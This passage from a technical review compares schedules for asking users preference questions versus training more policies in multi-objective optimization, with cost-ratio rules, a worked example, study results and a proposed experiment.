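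*Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025) compares ways of pairing options in questions when producing and judging options both take resources. If only judging takes resources, it works best to compare two new options in each question. If producing and judging take similar resources, it is better to compare each new option with the previous one. If producing takes most of the resources, comparing each new option with five earlier ones does better. Policy training resembles this last case. If training a policy takes an hour and answering a question takes ten seconds, making five comparisons per new policy takes only about 1% more time than making one.

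Reymond and colleagues also matched both budgets when they compared planned and evenly spaced questions on bandit problems. Huber and colleagues compared interactive and a-posteriori versions with the same number of questions, but did not match the number of designs evaluated.

### Another question or another training run

A program can also set its own schedule by calculating, at each step, which action promises more for its cost:

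(expected utility of the recommendation after the action − expected utility now) / cost

Ungredda and Branke use this rule until the budget runs out. Around four questions were enough on the problem with the narrowest Pareto front, and wider fronts needed more. The rule did about as well as asking the best possible number of questions at regular intervals with well-chosen pairs, without requiring anyone to know that number in advance.

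*Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization* (Haltia, Hyvönen and Kaski, 2026) uses the same rule for a different problem, where the utility is known and an expert's comparisons help predict how designs will perform. It divides the expected gain by the cost because subtracting the cost can favour high-cost actions that gain little per unit of cost. Suppose a training run adds 0.5 to expected utility at a cost of 0.3, and a question adds 0.15 at a cost of 0.01. Subtraction favours training, by 0.20 to 0.14, although the question adds nine times as much per unit of cost. Division suits a fixed budget. Without one, the program still needs subtraction to determine when no action is worth its cost and it should stop.

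Looking only one step ahead can end the process too soon, as in Boutilier's ring of six outcomes. Suppose the robot has learned A, C and D and knows that one more run would produce B. Its user has w = 0.5 and makes no mistakes, but the robot initially treats every w as equally likely.

| Answers so far | Value of the best question | Value of training B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 ("A or C?") | 0.50 |
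| C over A | 0.18 ("C or D?") | 0 |
| C over A, C over D | 0 | 0 |

After two answers, w lies between 0.2 and 0.545. C is the best of the three learned policies throughout that range, so another question about them can't change the recommendation. Training B alone can't change it either, because C has the higher expected utility. The program therefore stops and the user loses 0.5, even though training B and then asking "B or C?" would together be worth 0.15. The expected-improvement rule in Lin and colleagues' third step avoids this problem by counting a new design's improvement under each possible utility function, on the assumption that the user will choose at the end.

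*QUIVER* (Burnat, 2026), the most recent test of such a controller, charges 5 units for evaluating a design, 1 for a comparison and 1.15 for asking how far one score would have to change to make two options equally good. The controller had the lowest average loss on the two harder problems. On the hardest, its loss was 2.82 ± 1.4 over five runs, compared with 3.77 ± 0.91 for a version that never asked and assumed equal weights, but that gap is well within the variation between runs. Burnat lists a fixed alternating schedule among the competitors but omits it from the table of results. The controller also scores questions by how much they reduce uncertainty and evaluations by how much they increase utility, so changing the scale of the design scores could change what it does next.

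In a further test, each of the harder questions raised the penalty for asking the next one, to imitate fatigue. At the highest rate of fatigue, the program asked 70 questions instead of 159, and its average loss rose from zero to 0.14. Real fatigue would probably also make the answers less accurate, which the test left out.

### The experiment that would decide

No published study seems to have compared all three schedules on policies that an agent has to train, with the same amount of training and the same number of questions. A useful study would give every program 60 training runs and 40 comparison questions, on tasks with two, four and six objectives. The first program would ask all its questions after the last run, the second would ask two after every three runs, and the third would ask eight after every 12. The fourth would ask all 40 after the first 12 runs, to separate the effect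 of early answers from that of repeated sessions.

All four should use the same learning algorithm, response model and rule for choosing questions. The study could use the 200 simulated users from the previous section's test protocol, including those who change their minds. It should record the final utility loss, the losses during training and the number of interruptions, then repeat the test with 20 users per task. The program that asks last could pool the 20 users' training into one shared set of 1,200 policies, while the others would have to divide the training between users or reuse policies.

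Simulated users can't show whether early questions anchor a person's preferences. To test this, researchers could randomly assign people to question schedules and, a week later, have them choose between their own policy and the ones the other schedules would have recommended, without telling them which is which.

### Choosing a schedule

Asking afterwards is better when training is safe and takes little compute, there are only two or three objectives, or many users will share the set of learned policies. It also suits a user whose preferences are likely to change, and a designer who doesn't trust any assumed form of utility, provided the set includes policies that aren't optimal for any weighted sum of the objectives.

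Asking throughout learning makes sense when every action already affects the user and answering is easy, as when someone types a request at each visit. The program should still wait to ask until its estimates are good enough for an answer to rule something out.

For one user with four or more objectives and slow training, I would alternate between training batches of policies and asking questions. The first batch should cover a wide range of policies without any questions, so that the user can see roughly what is possible. A user who is available only once should get the questions after that batch, while enough training remains to act on the answers. If the user is available more than once, I would save a few questions for the end, because the last batch may contain a policy they like better than any they have seen.
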